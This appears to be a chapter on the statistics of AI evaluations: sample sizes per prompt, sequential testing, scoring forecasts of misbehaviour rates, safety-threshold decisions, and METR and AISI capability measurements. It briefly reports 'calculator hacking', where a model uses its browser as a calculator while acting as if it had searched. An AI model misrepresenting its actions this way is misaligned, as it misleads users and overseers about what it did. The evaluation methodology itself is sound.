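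The choice of statistic may explain much of the disagreement. Having few ratings per item adds noise to an average score but no bias, so if new items are free, it is better to add items than to collect more ratings for each one. A statistic that compares how ratings are distributed within each item can be biased when there are few ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that some distribution-sensitive statistics reached significance with only 1,000 responses in total on two datasets, but needed 40 to 100 responses per item.

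Sometimes the evaluator can't add items. On SWE-bench Verified, where prediction noise dominates, Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per task would cut the standard error of a difference between two closely related models to about a quarter.

### When a new item is expensive

In the misalignment benchmark, each new combination of model and dataset requires a fine-tuning run, while another answer to a multiple-choice question is cheap.

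Let $F$ be the fixed cost of a new item, measured in samples. The budget is now $B=m(F+n)$, and the expected squared error becomes

$$\frac{c(F+n)}{B}+\frac{g^2}{n^2}.$$

The extra term $cF/B$ does not depend on $n$, so the formula for the best $n$ stays the same. But the same number of items now requires a much larger budget, which raises the best $n$.

Suppose $F=1{,}000$ in the AUROC example. Testing 280 items with 15 samples each is then equivalent to a budget of 284,200 samples. With that budget, the rule gives about 63 samples per item on 267 items. The evaluator tests 13 fewer items and cuts the bias from 0.020 to 0.005. Chen and colleagues use 4,000 answers to estimate each average rate. That would be wasteful if new models and datasets were free, but it is easier to justify when each combination needs its own training run.

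### Estimating the constants from a pilot

Evaluators rarely know $c$ and $g$ in advance. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015), which treats a similar budget problem, describes a common solution: spend a small part of the budget on a pilot study and estimate the constants from that. For AUROC, $c$ is the number of pilot items multiplied by the squared standard error. To estimate $g$, the evaluator can compare the AUROCs from all $n$ samples and from half of them, as in the earlier extrapolation. They differ by about $g/n$, so

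$$g \approx n\,(A_n-A_{n/2}).$$

This estimate is noisy when the pilot has few items.

A smaller model can sometimes be used to estimate how many prompt rewordings a larger one needs. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many rewordings put the average score within 0.01 of its long-run value at least 90 percent of the time. The number for Llama 3.1 8B was a safe upper bound for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. This result for average scores may not hold for threshold labels, because two models can have very different shares of items near the threshold.

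### Why repeated checks cause errors

Giving every item the same number of samples wastes many of them on items that are easy to label. But an ordinary 95 percent interval is right less than 95 percent of the time if we check it after every few samples and stop once it excludes the threshold, because its 95 percent coverage applies to a single check at a planned sample size.

If an item's true rate equals the threshold, the chance that at least one interval excludes the threshold is, in the normal approximation, 5 percent with one check, 14 percent with five equally spaced checks, and 25 percent with twenty. It approaches 100 percent if the checks continue indefinitely. The chance rises because the measured rate fluctuates as samples come in, and the evaluator stops at the first extreme value, even though later samples might have reversed the result.

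### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a check after every sample. It is called the sequential probability ratio test. For a threshold of 0.5, it could work as follows:

1. Choose a rate on each side of the threshold, say $p_0=0.4$ and $p_1=0.6$, and a permitted error rate at each, say 5 percent.
2. Start a running total at zero. If a sample shows the behaviour, add $\ln(p_1/p_0)=0.405$. If not, add $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}=-0.405$.
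3. Label the item positive when the total reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$, and negative when it reaches $-2.94$. Otherwise, draw another sample.

In this case the test stops when one outcome leads the other by 8. The total is the logarithm of how many times more probable the observed samples are under $p_1$ than under $p_0$, so every sequence that ends in a positive label is at least 19 times as probable under $p_1$ as under $p_0$. Together these sequences have a probability of at most 1 under $p_1$, and therefore at most 1/19, or 5.3 percent, under $p_0$. This limit already accounts for the repeated checks of the total.

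| true rate | average samples | wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 53 | 17% |
| 0.60 | 37 | 4% |
| 0.70 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 10 | almost none |

At a true rate of 0.6, a fixed sample would need about 76 responses to do as well. In the running example, the test would use an average of about 23 samples per prompt, close to the original 21, but would mislabel only 4.3 percent of prompts instead of 8.4 percent. A fixed design would need 85 samples per prompt to match that error rate. The test would also raise the ceiling AUROC from 0.978 to 0.994.

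The error limit holds at $p_0$, $p_1$ and more extreme rates, but not at rates between $p_0$ and $p_1$. The test eventually stops sampling items at the threshold, but it does not settle how to label them. The rate measured when the test stops tends to be too extreme, so an evaluator who also needs the rate should estimate it from fresh samples.

For a threshold of 0.05, the evaluator could choose $p_0=0.02$ and $p_1=0.10$. Each occurrence adds 1.61 to the log-likelihood ratio, and each harmless sample subtracts 0.085. Two occurrences in the first five samples are enough for a positive label, and 35 harmless samples in a row give a negative one.

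### Choosing which prompt to sample next

Wald's test is a rule for when to stop sampling one item, whereas the method by Kher and colleagues is for choosing which prompt in a set to sample next. Longjohn and colleagues presented an earlier version of this method in 2025. Let $\gamma$ be the probability, under a prompt's Beta posterior, that its true rate is at or below the threshold. The prompt then contributes $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ to the variance of the number of prompts above the threshold. At each step, the method samples the prompt for which one more sample is expected to reduce this contribution the most, then updates that prompt's posterior.

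With $t=0.5$ and a uniform prior, a prompt with 2 occurrences in 4 samples has an expected reduction of 0.024, about 20 times that of a prompt with 4 in 4. The expected reduction falls to 0.0016 after 50 occurrences in 100 samples, so a prompt at the threshold doesn't use up the whole budget.

Kher and colleagues tested two versions. The greedy version calculates the expected reduction from each posterior's mean, while Thompson sampling uses a random draw from each posterior. They stored many responses to each prompt, used them to simulate 1,000 runs of each version, and compared the results with sampling all prompts equally. The greedy version did slightly better. It needed 43 to 44 percent fewer responses than equal sampling on two tests of AI agents, GAIA and ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). On MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers to the same prompts, they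 report a reduction of more than 50 percent in responses.

It saved nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, at a threshold of 0.95. The model refused nearly all the requests almost every time, so most of them needed about the same number of samples to show that their refusal rates were above 0.95. At thresholds of 0.8 and below, a few samples were enough to classify most requests, and the saving was 54 to 84 percent.

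These savings measure how quickly the method approaches the answer it would give using every stored response, which may differ from the true answer. Kher and colleagues also measured errors against a plain count of prompts whose measured rate exceeded the threshold. Against that count, with an average of 10 samples per prompt, the error from equal sampling was 1.11 times the greedy error on GAIA, down from 3.40, and 1.02 times on ALFWorld, down from 3.01. The plain counts are noisy too, because they use 20 responses per prompt, so neither comparison shows how much closer the method gets to the true number.

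Simulations give a clearer test because the true rates are known. The method reached the correct count faster than equal sampling when half the prompts had a rate of 0.75 and the rest almost 1, with a threshold of 0.95. It made no difference when all prompts had the same rate, and it helped little when 95 prompts had rates of almost 1 and five had rates of 0.93, just below the threshold.

An evaluator can also use the method to compare two systems, but choosing prompts separately for each system would give them different numbers of samples on the same prompt. Kher and colleagues therefore add the expected reductions for the two systems and sample both on the prompt with the largest total. In a simulation with an average of half a sample per prompt for each system, this identified the better system in 84 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent for equal sampling. Choosing prompts separately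 identified it in 92 percent of runs, but the two systems then rarely got the same number of samples on a prompt.

The posterior remains valid when earlier results determine which prompt to sample next, whereas an ordinary confidence interval requires a sample size fixed in advance. But if the prior is uniform and many true rates lie just below the threshold, an evaluator who stops sampling whenever the posterior looks convincing will label too many prompts positive.

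## Scoring forecasts against rates instead of labels

A hard label records only which side of the threshold a prompt's rate is on. At a threshold of 0.5, prompts with true rates of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, while prompts with rates of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite ones. A forecaster who predicts a rate of 0.5 for the last two is off by only 0.01 on each, but a score based on labels doesn't reflect that accuracy.

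Reducing a rate to a label does little harm when a real decision depends on the threshold. If a developer retrains any model that complies with a harmful request more than half the time, rates of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same action, so a forecast is useful if it correctly predicts whether the rate is above 0.5.

If the evaluator picks the threshold arbitrarily, a different threshold could give a different AUROC. Wang and Chang (2011), in *Evaluating the diagnostic powers of variables and their linear combinations*, describe the same problem in medicine. Doctors diagnose diabetes partly from glycosylated haemoglobin, a continuous blood measure, using a cut-off recommended by health institutes. When the institutes revise the cut-off, the measured accuracy of other tests can change, even though the tests and the patients are the same.

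### Squared error against the measured rate

An evaluator can skip the label and compare each forecast $x$ with the measured rate $k/n$. The squared error splits into three terms:

$$\left(x-\tfrac kn\right)^2 = (x-p)^2 - 2(x-p)\left(\tfrac kn-p\right) + \left(\tfrac kn-p\right)^2.$$

Over repeated sampling, $k/n-p$ averages zero, so the middle term disappears as long as the forecaster has not seen the samples. The last term averages to the variance of the measured rate. The expected squared error is therefore

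$$(x-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The second term does not contain the forecast, so sampling noise adds the same expected amount to every forecaster's error and does not change the forecasters' expected ranking, even with one sample per item. As with average ratings, when new items are freely available, an evaluator should therefore add items instead of taking more samples per item.

To estimate the actual error $(x-p)^2$, the evaluator can subtract the same noise estimate that corrects the spread of measured rates. In terms of the count, it is

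$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n^2(n-1)},$$

which is unbiased because the average of $k(n-k)$ is $n(n-1)p(1-p)$. This needs at least two samples per item. For the request for a copyrighted passage, with 3 full answers in 20, the correction is $51/7{,}600 = 0.0067$.

| forecast | squared error against 0.15 | after subtracting the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
| 0.10 | 0.0025 | −0.0042 |

A single item can have a negative corrected error, so only the average over many items is useful. The gap between the two forecasts is 0.0075 with or without the correction.

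### Why the Brier score on labels rewards a different forecast

The Brier score is the squared error between a probability forecast and a yes-or-no outcome. When the outcome is a thresholded label, the best forecast for an item is the probability that its label is positive, which depends on how many samples the evaluator draws. At a true rate of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.5, the best forecast is 0.55 with one sample, 0.68 with 21 and 0.92 with 201. If the forecast is scored against the measured rate instead, the best forecast is 0.55 for any number of samples.

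The next table gives the average scores of four forecasters in the running example, with 21 samples per prompt. Lower is better.

| forecast | squared error against the measured rate | Brier score against the label |
|---|---|---|
| the true rate | 0.008 | 0.094 |
| the chance of a positive label | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 1 above the threshold, 0 below | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| always 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.250 |

When forecasts are scored against labels, a forecaster who gives every prompt's true rate exactly does worse than one who knows only which side of the threshold each prompt is on. The evaluator therefore has to tell forecasters whether to predict the rate or the label. The misalignment benchmark asks for the probability of a positive label, so its forecasts should be scored against labels.

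### Ranking without a threshold

Squared error penalises a forecaster who ranks items correctly but predicts half the true rate for each. An evaluator who cares only about ranking can use one of several measures that work like AUROC but do not need a single threshold.

Concordance is the share of pairs in which the item with the higher measured rate also has the higher score. Pairs with equal measured rates don't count, and tied scores count half. Obuchowski proposed a measure of this kind in 2006 for medical tests whose reference result is continuous. *Performance of Biomarkers FibroTest, ActiTest, SteatoTest, and NashTest* applied a version for ordered categories to liver disease. This version averages the AUROCs for every pair of disease stages, with weights that account for how far apart the stages are. An evaluator could sort measured rates into bands and average the AUROCs for every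 pair of bands in the same way.

Wang and Chang keep the threshold but average over it. They compute an ordinary AUROC at each threshold $c$ and weight the results by a density $w(c)$:

$$\text{average AUROC} = \int \text{AUROC}(c)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

The weights can follow the distribution of the measured values or be concentrated on a range that people consider plausible. When a threshold puts every item in the same class, the AUROC is set to 0.5. The variance is estimated with a bootstrap.

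Answer-level AUROC gives each sampled answer its own label. It is the probability that a random answer showing the behaviour has a higher score than a random answer that doesn't. If a forecaster sees only the prompt, all answers to that prompt get the same score. For two prompts with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that the first gives the bad answer and the second the harmless one is $p_1(1-p_2)$, and the chance of the reverse is $p_2(1-p_1)$. These differ by $p_1-p_2$, which leads to

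$$\text{answer-level AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{\text{average of } (p_1-p_2)\,\text{sign}(s_1-s_2)}{4\theta(1-\theta)},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores and $\theta$ is the average rate. Each pair of prompts thus counts in proportion to the gap between their rates.

Even a forecaster who knows every true rate can't get a perfect answer-level AUROC, because a prompt with a rate of 0.6 still produces some harmless answers. If true rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average gap between two rates is 1/3 and $\theta=1/2$, so the ceiling is $1/2+1/3=5/6$, as it was for labels from one sample. In the rare-behaviour example, where the average rate is 0.05, the ceiling is 0.76. A detector that reads the answers can exceed these ceilings.

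The table shows the effect of each choice when true rates are evenly spread and the number of samples is unlimited.

| measure | question it answers | knows every true rate | knows only the side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC at 0.5 | Which items exceed this threshold? | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUROC averaged over all thresholds | Which items exceed a threshold still to be chosen? | 1.000 | 0.847 |
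| concordance | Which of two items shows the behaviour more often? | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| answer-level AUROC | Which answers will show the behaviour? | 0.833 | 0.750 |

Sampling noise affects these measures differently. With 21 samples per prompt, the ceiling AUROC in the running example is 0.978 at every threshold, so any weighted average over thresholds has the same ceiling. The best possible concordance is only about 0.92, because many pairs of prompts have nearly equal true rates and their measured order is nearly random. Answer-level AUROC has almost no bias from small samples, because $k_1/n-k_2/n$ is an unbiased estimate of $p_1-p_2$, so it suits evaluations with many prompts and only a few answers to each.

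### Soft labels

The posterior probabilities used to estimate prevalence can also serve as soft labels in an AUROC. An item whose rate exceeds the threshold with probability $w$ counts as $w$ of a positive and $1-w$ of a negative. With a uniform prior and a threshold of 0.5, an item with 11 occurrences in 21 samples counts as 0.58 of a positive, and an item with 16 occurrences counts as 0.99.

Soft labels do not remove the bias from the AUROC, even when the prior matches the real spread of rates. In the running example, a forecaster who knows every true rate gets 0.978 against hard labels and 0.957 against soft ones. The measured rate already differs from the true rate because of sampling noise, and converting it to a probability splits the item's weight between the two classes, which adds the same amount of noise again. A prior that depended on each item's score could avoid this, but the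 evaluator would first have to know how scores relate to rates, which is what the AUROC is supposed to measure.

A different use of soft labels is to estimate the best AUROC that any forecaster could achieve. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, study the case where each item has a probability of being positive and its label is a single random draw. In the terms used here, that is the ceiling for answer-level AUROC:

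$$\text{ceiling} = 1-\frac{\text{average of } \min\{p_1(1-p_2),\,p_2(1-p_1)\}}{2\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

With evenly spread rates, the average minimum is 1/12 and the ceiling is again 5/6.

If the true rates of $m$ random items and the overall average $\theta$ are known, the error of this estimate is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(\theta(1-\theta)m)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. For 200 items, $\theta=0.5$ and 95 percent confidence, this bound is 0.27, which is too loose to be of much use. It is loose because it must hold for every possible spread of rates. If the rates were evenly spread, the standard error would be only about 0.01.

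Using measured rates in the formula gives a ceiling that is too high, because measured rates are more spread out than true rates. When the correct ceiling is 0.833, the expected estimate is about 0.85 with 21 samples per item and 0.89 with 5. With one sample it is 1, because every item then has a measured rate of exactly 0 or 1.

Ushio and colleagues also allow for averaged labels that are systematically distorted, if the distortion preserves their order and each item has one clean label. They sort the items by averaged label and fit the non-decreasing curve that best matches the clean labels. With $n$ samples per item and $m$ items, the error is of order $n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/3}$. The first term comes from noise in the averages and the second from fitting the curve, so a small error requires many samples per item and many items.

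In a test on 10,000 synthetic points with distorted but noise-free soft labels, the fitted curve brought the estimates close to the true optimum, while estimates from the uncorrected labels missed it by about ten times the width of their confidence intervals. The method might suit an evaluator whose judge model flags too many harmless answers, because a person could check one answer per prompt to supply the clean label.

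### Leaving out borderline items

An evaluator can also keep the score unchanged and drop items whose confidence interval contains the threshold. In the running example, this removes the 36 percent of prompts with counts from 7 to 14 and cuts the share of wrong labels from 8.4 percent to about 0.5 percent.

The remaining prompts are also easier to rank. A forecaster might know the true rate of half the prompts, chosen at random, and give the others random scores between 0 and 1.

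| prompts | labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| all | from true rates | 0.750 |
| all | from 21 samples | 0.739 |
| borderline prompts removed | from 21 samples | 0.788 |

Label noise lowers this forecaster's AUROC by 0.011, and removing borderline prompts raises it by 0.049. The AUROC without borderline prompts correctly describes how well the forecaster separates clear cases, but it overstates performance on the full set by more than the noisy labels understate it.

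An evaluator who excludes items should report the AUROC with and without them, and the share removed. The evaluator should fix the exclusion rule before anyone looks at the forecasters' scores. Studies that use different rules, or different numbers of samples under the same rule, test forecasters on different sets of items.

### Forecasting from four or ten runs per prompt

Recent forecasting studies have used measured rates or averages as targets, with very different numbers of samples. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, sampled four answers to each of 500,000 training prompts. They forecast the average activations of a model's answers (the internal numbers it computes while producing them) from its activations on the prompt alone. A neural network's forecasts reached an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.87 on new prompts from the same source, and 0.73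 and 0.68 on two other sets. Noise in the four-answer averages counts as unexplained variance, so even a perfect forecast of the expected activations would score below 1.

Sampling more answers per training prompt helped only a little. With 100,000 training prompts, the network's $R^2$ rose from 0.847 with two answers per prompt to 0.860 with four, 0.867 with eight and 0.870 with sixteen, measured against the same sixteen-answer averages. We would expect this from training on squared error, because noisy targets do not change which forecast is best on average.

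He and Jiralerspong then used the forecasts to predict unwanted behaviour on 532 held-out prompts, with a judge model labelling all four answers to each. One of their measures was answer-level AUROC. They gave all four answers to a prompt the same score, so the highest possible AUROC was below 1 wherever those answers had different labels. In each of four groups of behaviour, at least one of their four types of forecast beat a predictor trained directly on the prompt's activations. The best type differed between groups, and because they compared four types, a small lead could be due to chance.

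In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran a reasoning model ten times on each prompt. Their forecaster reads one run and predicts how often the other runs give the same answer. If $c$ of $n$ valid runs gave that answer, the target is $(c-1)/(n-1)$, which leaves out the run the forecaster has already seen. An answer that appears in 7 of 10 runs has a target of 6/9, or 0.67.

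They trained the forecaster on squared error and scored forecasts by Spearman correlation, which compares their order with that of the targets. On 225 test prompts, the trained forecaster scored 0.571, compared with 0.305 for GPT-5.4 and 0.308 for Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same runs. A bootstrap that resampled whole prompts gave an interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the lead over GPT-5.4.

Most of the lead over Opus came from one of the three datasets, a set of logic puzzles, where the forecaster scored 0.627 and Opus 0.069. On a set of factual claims, Opus did slightly better, with 0.607 against 0.580. Noise in the targets lowers all these correlations. If true rates were evenly spread between 0 and 1, even a forecaster who knew them would have a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with rates estimated from nine runs.

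Levy and colleagues also tested a second task, predicting how much removing part of a prompt changes the answer. They kept only prompts with the same answer in at least 70 percent of the original runs, so that the targets would reflect the removal rather than random variation, but this rule is itself a noisy threshold. A prompt whose main answer has a true rate of exactly 0.7 passes 65 percent of the time, and its measured rate when it passes averages 0.79. If removing a sentence has no effect, the new runs will still average 0.70, so the target, the relative fall in the rate, will show an effect of about 0.10 where there is none. The trained forecaster's lead was much smaller on this task, where it scored 0.731 against 0.690 for Opus and 0.672 for GPT-5.4.

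### Forecasting misbehaviour in real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast rates that are far lower. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next response, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those responses to forecast the rate after release. The study covered 20 types of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations.

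Squared error is a poor measure of forecasts for very low rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. The squared error for this 21-fold miss is about the same as for a forecast of 0.5000 when the actual rate is 0.5003.

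For their main tests they used the binomial negative log-likelihood instead. If $K$ of $N$ real responses show the behaviour, a forecast $x$ gets the penalty

$$-\frac{K\ln x+(N-K)\ln(1-x)}{N}.$$

Like squared error, this score is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true rate. It becomes infinite if the forecast is 0 and the behaviour occurs once, so they calculated each forecast from a simulated count $K$ out of $N$ as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, the mean of the Jeffreys posterior.

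Across 60 combinations of model release and type of misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation could come from lasting differences between types, since sexual content was roughly 100 times as common as extremism in GPT-5.2's traffic. A stricter test compares the forecasts with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat that assumption on 11 of 20 types, but their average penalty was slightly higher ($p=0.66$).

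The calculator-hacking miss could explain that result by itself. Its penalty was about 0.0007 higher than a perfect forecast's, while the total shortfall over all 20 types was about 0.00065. How much the miss contributed to the shortfall depends on how well the previous model's rate predicted the same type. The simulation did beat forecasts based on prompts chosen to provoke misbehaviour ($p=0.047$), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmed, because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

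They also checked whether each forecast got the direction of change right, which turns the rates back into hard labels.

| changes included | simulation correct | provoking prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| all | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Some of the small changes have no reliable direction. Violent content went from 11.3 to 11.4 cases per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and both methods were marked wrong for predicting a fall. Even with 600,000 responses, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.4 per 100,000. Leaving out the small changes raised the simulation's accuracy from 74 to 92 percent but lowered the provoking prompts' accuracy from 59 to 54 percent, so the gap between the methods depends heavily on which changes are scored.

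## Deciding whether a model or a detector meets a safety threshold

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough. Suppose the model must comply with harmful requests at most 10 percent of the time, and testers find 4 cases of compliance in 20 samples. The measured rate is 20 percent, twice the limit, but a model with a true rate of exactly 10 percent would produce 4 or more cases in 13 percent of such tests. The developer can truthfully report that testing did not show the rate to be above the limit, but testing did not show it to be within the limit either.

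### Two rules for the same count

The two claims correspond to two decision rules. A lower-bound rule treats the model as unsafe only if a lower confidence bound for its rate is above the threshold. An upper-bound rule treats the model as safe only if an upper confidence bound is below the threshold. The table applies both to a threshold of 0.1, using exact one-sided 95 percent bounds.

| samples | shown to be below 0.1 | neither | shown to be above 0.1 |
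|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | impossible | 0 to 4 cases | 5 or more |
| 100 | 0 to 4 cases | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |
| 1,000 | 0 to 84 cases | 85 to 116 | 117 or more |

The rules give different decisions for every count in the middle column. With 20 samples, a developer who releases any model "not shown to be above" the threshold would release one with a true rate of 0.15 about 83 percent of the time. Testing less makes release even more likely, which is a bad incentive if the developer also pays for the tests.

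The upper-bound rule reverses that incentive, but it holds back many safe models. With 100 samples, a model with a true rate of 0.05, half the limit, has only a 44 percent chance of getting the 4 or fewer cases it needs to pass. The upper-bound rule is still the natural choice for severe harms, because a wrong release does more harm than a delay. The lower-bound rule makes more sense for an accusation, such as a public claim that a competitor's model breaks its own policy.

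### The bound after zero occurrences

Often the behaviour never appears in testing. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of zero occurrences in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95 percent bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero occurrences in 20 trials give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.139 on the true rate (the approximation $3/n$ gives 0.15), and zero in 300 give 0.01. One occurrence in $n$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

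A model whose true rate is well below the limit can still fail this test. If the limit is 0.01 and the true rate is 0.001, 299 trials contain at least one occurrence 26 percent of the time. The evaluator could use a larger test that tolerates one or two occurrences, but has to choose it before testing begins. Adding trials after an unwelcome result invalidates the ordinary bound, for the same reason that other repeated checks do.

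The bound applies only to the kind of trial that the evaluator ran. The rate in deployment can be far above $3/n$ if users write different prompts or attackers search for prompts that work. Repeated samples on a few prompts reveal little about how the model behaves on others. Zero occurrences in 3,000 samples, 100 on each of 30 prompts, give a bound of 0.1 percent for the average rate on those 30 prompts. But the model could still routinely misbehave on almost 10 percent of all such prompts, because $n$ is only 30 when estimating that share. If the judge misses 40 percent of real cases, the bound on the actual rate rises to $5/n$.

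The same arithmetic applies to a test of high reliability, counting failures as the occurrences. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a given level. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring this length at 99 percent success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The same number of tasks, completed without a failure, would bring the bound on a model's failure rate down to 1 percent. METR adds that the share of broken or wrongly scored tasks must be far below 1 percent. If it were 2 percent, even a perfect model would score 98 percent and appear to fail the standard at every length.

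### Three of ten and six of ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated cyberattacks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, meaning a later version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

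| checkpoint | completed runs | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| earlier | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60 percent |
| newer | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83 percent |

These counts don't show that the newer checkpoint is better at this range. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, 9 successes in 20 runs would be split at least this unevenly 37 percent of the time. The case for an improvement is stronger with the results from a second range, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had never completed.

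Both intervals contain 50 percent, so the counts also don't show whether either checkpoint succeeds more than half the time. But 50 percent may be the wrong threshold for a dangerous capability, because a single success shows that the model can complete the attack, and an attacker who fails can try again. Even at a success rate of 11 percent, near the bottom of the earlier checkpoint's interval, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

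More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't make the ranges more like a real company. The ranges have no active defenders, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes that the earlier checkpoint can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The success rate was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

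### A time horizon of 8.5 to 55 hours

METR's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. It turns a threshold on a success rate into a number of hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the model gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With $T$ for the human time, the curve has the form

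$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = a-b\ln T,$$

which equals zero, for a success rate of one half, at $T=e^{a/b}$. For an 80 percent horizon the left side is $\ln 4$, so $T=e^{(a-1.39)/b}$. The same two constants determine both horizons, which has an odd consequence. As METR points out, doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon, because it makes the whole curve less steep.

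METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). Under a rule that requires extra safeguards once the horizon is shown to exceed 8 hours, this model would need them. If the limit were 16 hours, the result would not show whether the model is above or below it. A developer who had to show that the horizon is below 40 hours could not do so with this result.

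Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so the upper end of the interval depends heavily on those few tasks and on the shape of the curve. More runs per task would hardly narrow the interval. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have success rates around one half and each task is run six times, differences between tasks account for 92 percent of the variance in measured success rates, and the average success rate over five such tasks would have a standard error of 0.19.

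METR needs more long tasks, including some that the model fails. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, which tightened the intervals for recent models. This was soon not enough for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks and got an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that when a model fails too few tasks, little limits the estimate from above. METR added far longer tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

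AISI has the same difficulty with its horizon for cyber tasks, which uses a success rate of 80 percent. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every run. If we treat those six as a random sample of similar tasks, the exact version of the $3/n$ bound allows a failure rate of up to 39 percent, so these results alone cannot establish 80 percent reliability.

The published intervals also leave out error in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as known, although some are averages of a few attempts and others are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14 percent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Mythos Preview, that could reduce the lower end of the interval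 from 8.5 hours to 3.7, below the 8-hour limit. The same checks changed the estimated time for horizons to double by less than 10 percent, so the trend is more certain than whether any one model is above or below a limit.

The straight line in $\ln T$ is also an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced it with a flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

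### Forecasting queries worse than any in the test

When no test query exceeds a threshold, the $3/n$ bound gives an upper limit on the share of all queries that would. For 1,000 test queries the limit is 0.3 percent, which is not very reassuring for a model with millions of users. Jones and colleagues get a more specific forecast by also using how close the worst test queries came to the threshold.

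They first estimate each query's true rate, then fit a curve to the ten highest. For the most dangerous queries, they assume that the share $S$ with a true rate above $\tau$ follows

$$S(\tau) = c\,(-\ln\tau)^k.$$

This comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. The curve is a straight line when $\ln S$ is plotted against $\ln(-\ln\tau)$, so ordinary regression gives $c$ and $k$.

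Two points are enough to show how it works. Suppose that 1 in 100 test queries has a rate above 0.001 and 1 in 1,000 has a rate above 0.1. Since $-\ln 0.001$ is three times $-\ln 0.1$, and the share falls tenfold, $k=\ln10/\ln3=2.1$. The predicted share above 0.5 is

$$0.001\times\left(\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.1}\right)^{2.1} \approx 0.00008,$$

or 8 in 100,000. The forecast is sensitive to the most extreme query. If that query's rate were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the answer would be about 2 in 100,000, and if it were 0.2 the answer would be 26. Fitting ten queries instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

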